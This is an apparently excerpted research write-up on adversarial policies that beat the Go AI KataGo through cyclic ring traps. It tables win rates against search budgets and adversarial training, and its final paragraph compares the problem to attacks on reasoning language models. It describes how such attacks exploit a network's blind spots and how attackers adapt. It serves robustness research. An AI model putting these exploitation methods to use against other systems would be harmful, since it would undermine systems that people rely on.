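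Wang and colleagues name two other confounders. The adversary trained against victims using at most 131,072 visits, so a victim that searches far more is an unfamiliar opponent. More search may also lead KataGo to build fewer rings, without improving its judgment of those it does build. In the ten games the adversary lost to a 1,600-visit victim, however, KataGo built a ring or near-ring every time, so avoiding rings does not explain those results.

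### Testing positions without the adversary

To get around these problems, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on single positions. They took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to the 498-million-step cyclic-adversary. In each game, the team's expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, choosing positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. KataGo then searched each position with more visits. The adversary plays no part in this test, so its forecasts cannot affect the result.

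| KataGo's visits | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Correct in six short traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, for example by making a threat that the opponent must answer. The last column covers six more positions, in which the capture came three moves after KataGo's last chance. KataGo failed to solve one of these with a million visits but solved it with 2.5 million.

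This is the best evidence that search improves KataGo's judgment of rings, but it has two limits. KataGo had failed in every position at 1,600 visits, so the test could show corrections but no new mistakes. The traps also came from an adversary trained against victims using at most 256 visits, and KataGo still needed about 300 times its original search to solve eight of the ten positions.

The fully trained adversary creates positions that are much harder to solve. Wang and colleagues took five positions from random games that the adversary had won against a million-visit victim, and gave KataGo a billion visits to find the saving move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. At the speed quoted above, each search would take more than four days on consumer hardware. Five positions are a small sample, and the true failure rate could be as low as 48%, but even then KataGo would lose many games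 despite an impractical amount of search.

### Longer traps

One reason for the difference is that the final adversary's traps take longer to close. The expert counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to the capture of the ring in 25 wins by the older adversary against low-search victims and 25 by the final adversary against a ten-million-visit victim. The average was 6.36 moves for the older adversary and 8.36 for the final one (p = 0.0143). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.4 to 3.6 moves.

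Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary learned to prefer longer traps when it trained against victims that searched more. Both the adversary and the victim differ in this comparison, so it cannot isolate this cause. It also includes only games the adversary won, and a victim with ten million visits escapes more of the short traps. Wang and colleagues consider this selection effect too small to matter because the adversary won most of its games. But if the 28% of games it lost had all involved three-move traps, the average over all games would be about 6.9 moves, and selection would account for 1.5 of the two extra moves. This is an extreme case, but it shows that selection could explain a good part of the difference.

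A longer trap is much harder for tree search to discover, whatever its cause. KataGo's search predicts the adversary's moves with KataGo's own network, and adversarial MCTS corrects the same kind of mistake in the adversary's search. KataGo's network rates the moves that close the trap poorly, so the search seldom follows them. When the available moves have similar values, the selection formula divides visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. If each necessary adversary move had a probability of 5%, an invented figure, a trap that needs three of them would appear in about one walk in 8,000, and a trap that needs five would appear in about one in 3.2 million. The search also has to follow the line often enough to change the average value of the losing move.

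A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the later Go attacks, suggests that some of them work for a similar reason. The collapse is too many steps ahead for the network to detect, and the network may rate the relevant moves so low that search needs a very large number of visits to reach the collapse.

Wang and colleagues conclude that search improves robustness but cannot make an agent fully robust by itself. The position tests support the first claim for traps of moderate length. The evidence for the second is harder to dismiss, because the adversary kept winning even when the victim used more search than almost anyone could run, and it would probably have won more games with a better model of the victim.

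### Search combined with adversarial training

KataGo's developers tried a different remedy. From December 2022, they started about 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. David Wu spent several hours adding pairs of examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original cyclic-adversary won 118 of 2,000 games against a new network playing without search, and none of 400 when that network used 1,600 visits.

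Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, using about half the compute of its original training. The adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. The network therefore gained about 54 Elo points per doubling of visits, close to the figure for Latest, although this estimate has a wide margin of error because only 40 games were played at 100,000 visits. Adversarial training had made the attack less successful at every search budget, but had not made additional search much more effective against it.

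The defense also increased the compute needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues guess from the trend in the training curve that a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days, several times the compute used for the original attack. The new adversary also became more specialized, and its win rate against Latest with 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 56%.

### Newer attacks and newer networks

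*Adversarial policies in Go* now treats the May 2023 results as superseded by tests on a December 2023 network. In the published version of their follow-up, Tseng and colleagues report that the gift-adversary won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits. The big-adversary, a cyclic attack that builds an unusually large, oblong ring, won 56% against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

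The researchers also attacked two networks of their own. One had been through nine rounds of adversarial training, in which they alternately trained an attacker and a defender. The other used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's usual network design, which processes the board through local patterns.

The table gives the adversary's win rate at each number of victim visits. The last column converts the change in win rate between the two highest visit counts into Elo points.

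| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Victim's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 91% | 65% | 27% | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | – | 75% | 56% | 37 |
| Nine-round network | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 30 |
| Nine-round network | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 268 |
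| Nine-round network | Stall | 91% | 5% | – | 304 |
| Vision transformer | Transformer attacker | – | – | 78% | – |

Tseng and colleagues do not say how these adversaries modeled the victim, but the adversaries almost certainly used sampling, since they called the victim's network far less often than recursion would require. The modeling confounder therefore applies to this table too, and a better forecast of the victim's moves might have raised some of the win rates at 65,536 visits.

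Search works very well against some of these attacks. The atari-adversary leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture, and the stall-adversary begins by passing several times. Their win rates collapse between 512 and 4,096 visits. The gift-adversary's win rate also falls sharply above 1,024 visits, because its trap always closes within a small, fixed number of moves and a moderately deep search can expose it. In a cyclic attack, however, the victim's decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

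The nine-round network shows that testing against a single adversary can be misleading. At 4,096 visits it beats the atari-adversary in 96% of games but loses 59% to the ninth-round attacker. Both adversaries trained against it at no more than 512 visits, so exposure to large searches does not explain why one does so much better at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the starting network, the order of training opponents and chance all influence which attack an adversary finds. The difference also does not come from an entirely new weakness, since the atari attack still targets a cyclic group, as KataGo's developer points out in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*.

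Tseng and colleagues propose a useful standard for judging such results. They give a victim more search and compare its improvement against the adversary with its improvement against a copy of itself whose search budget stays fixed. For each defended network, the victim needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversary, a weak but specialized player, than to beat the copy.

Human players have shown that an attacker can exploit a searching victim without simulating it or querying its network. Pelrine learned the original cyclic attack from game records and, without computer help, beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. He later copied the big-adversary's approach and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. These games do not give a win rate.

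KataGo's developers added examples of the gift and continuous attacks to its training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the gift-adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The big-adversary beat this network after only 293 more GPU-days of training. This is the newest network Tseng and colleagues tested. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that same month, and the win rates above may not apply to them.

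Wang and colleagues also compare KataGo's search to methods that let language models explore alternatives or criticize their own answers before responding. The Go matches do not measure how much such reasoning protects a language model, but the same modeling problem could arise. An attack developed against quick answers may fail against longer reasoning because the attacker has not adapted to it. A fair test would let the attacker adapt at each reasoning budget and try several attacks. Tseng and colleagues similarly measure a system by the attack against which extra computation helps least.
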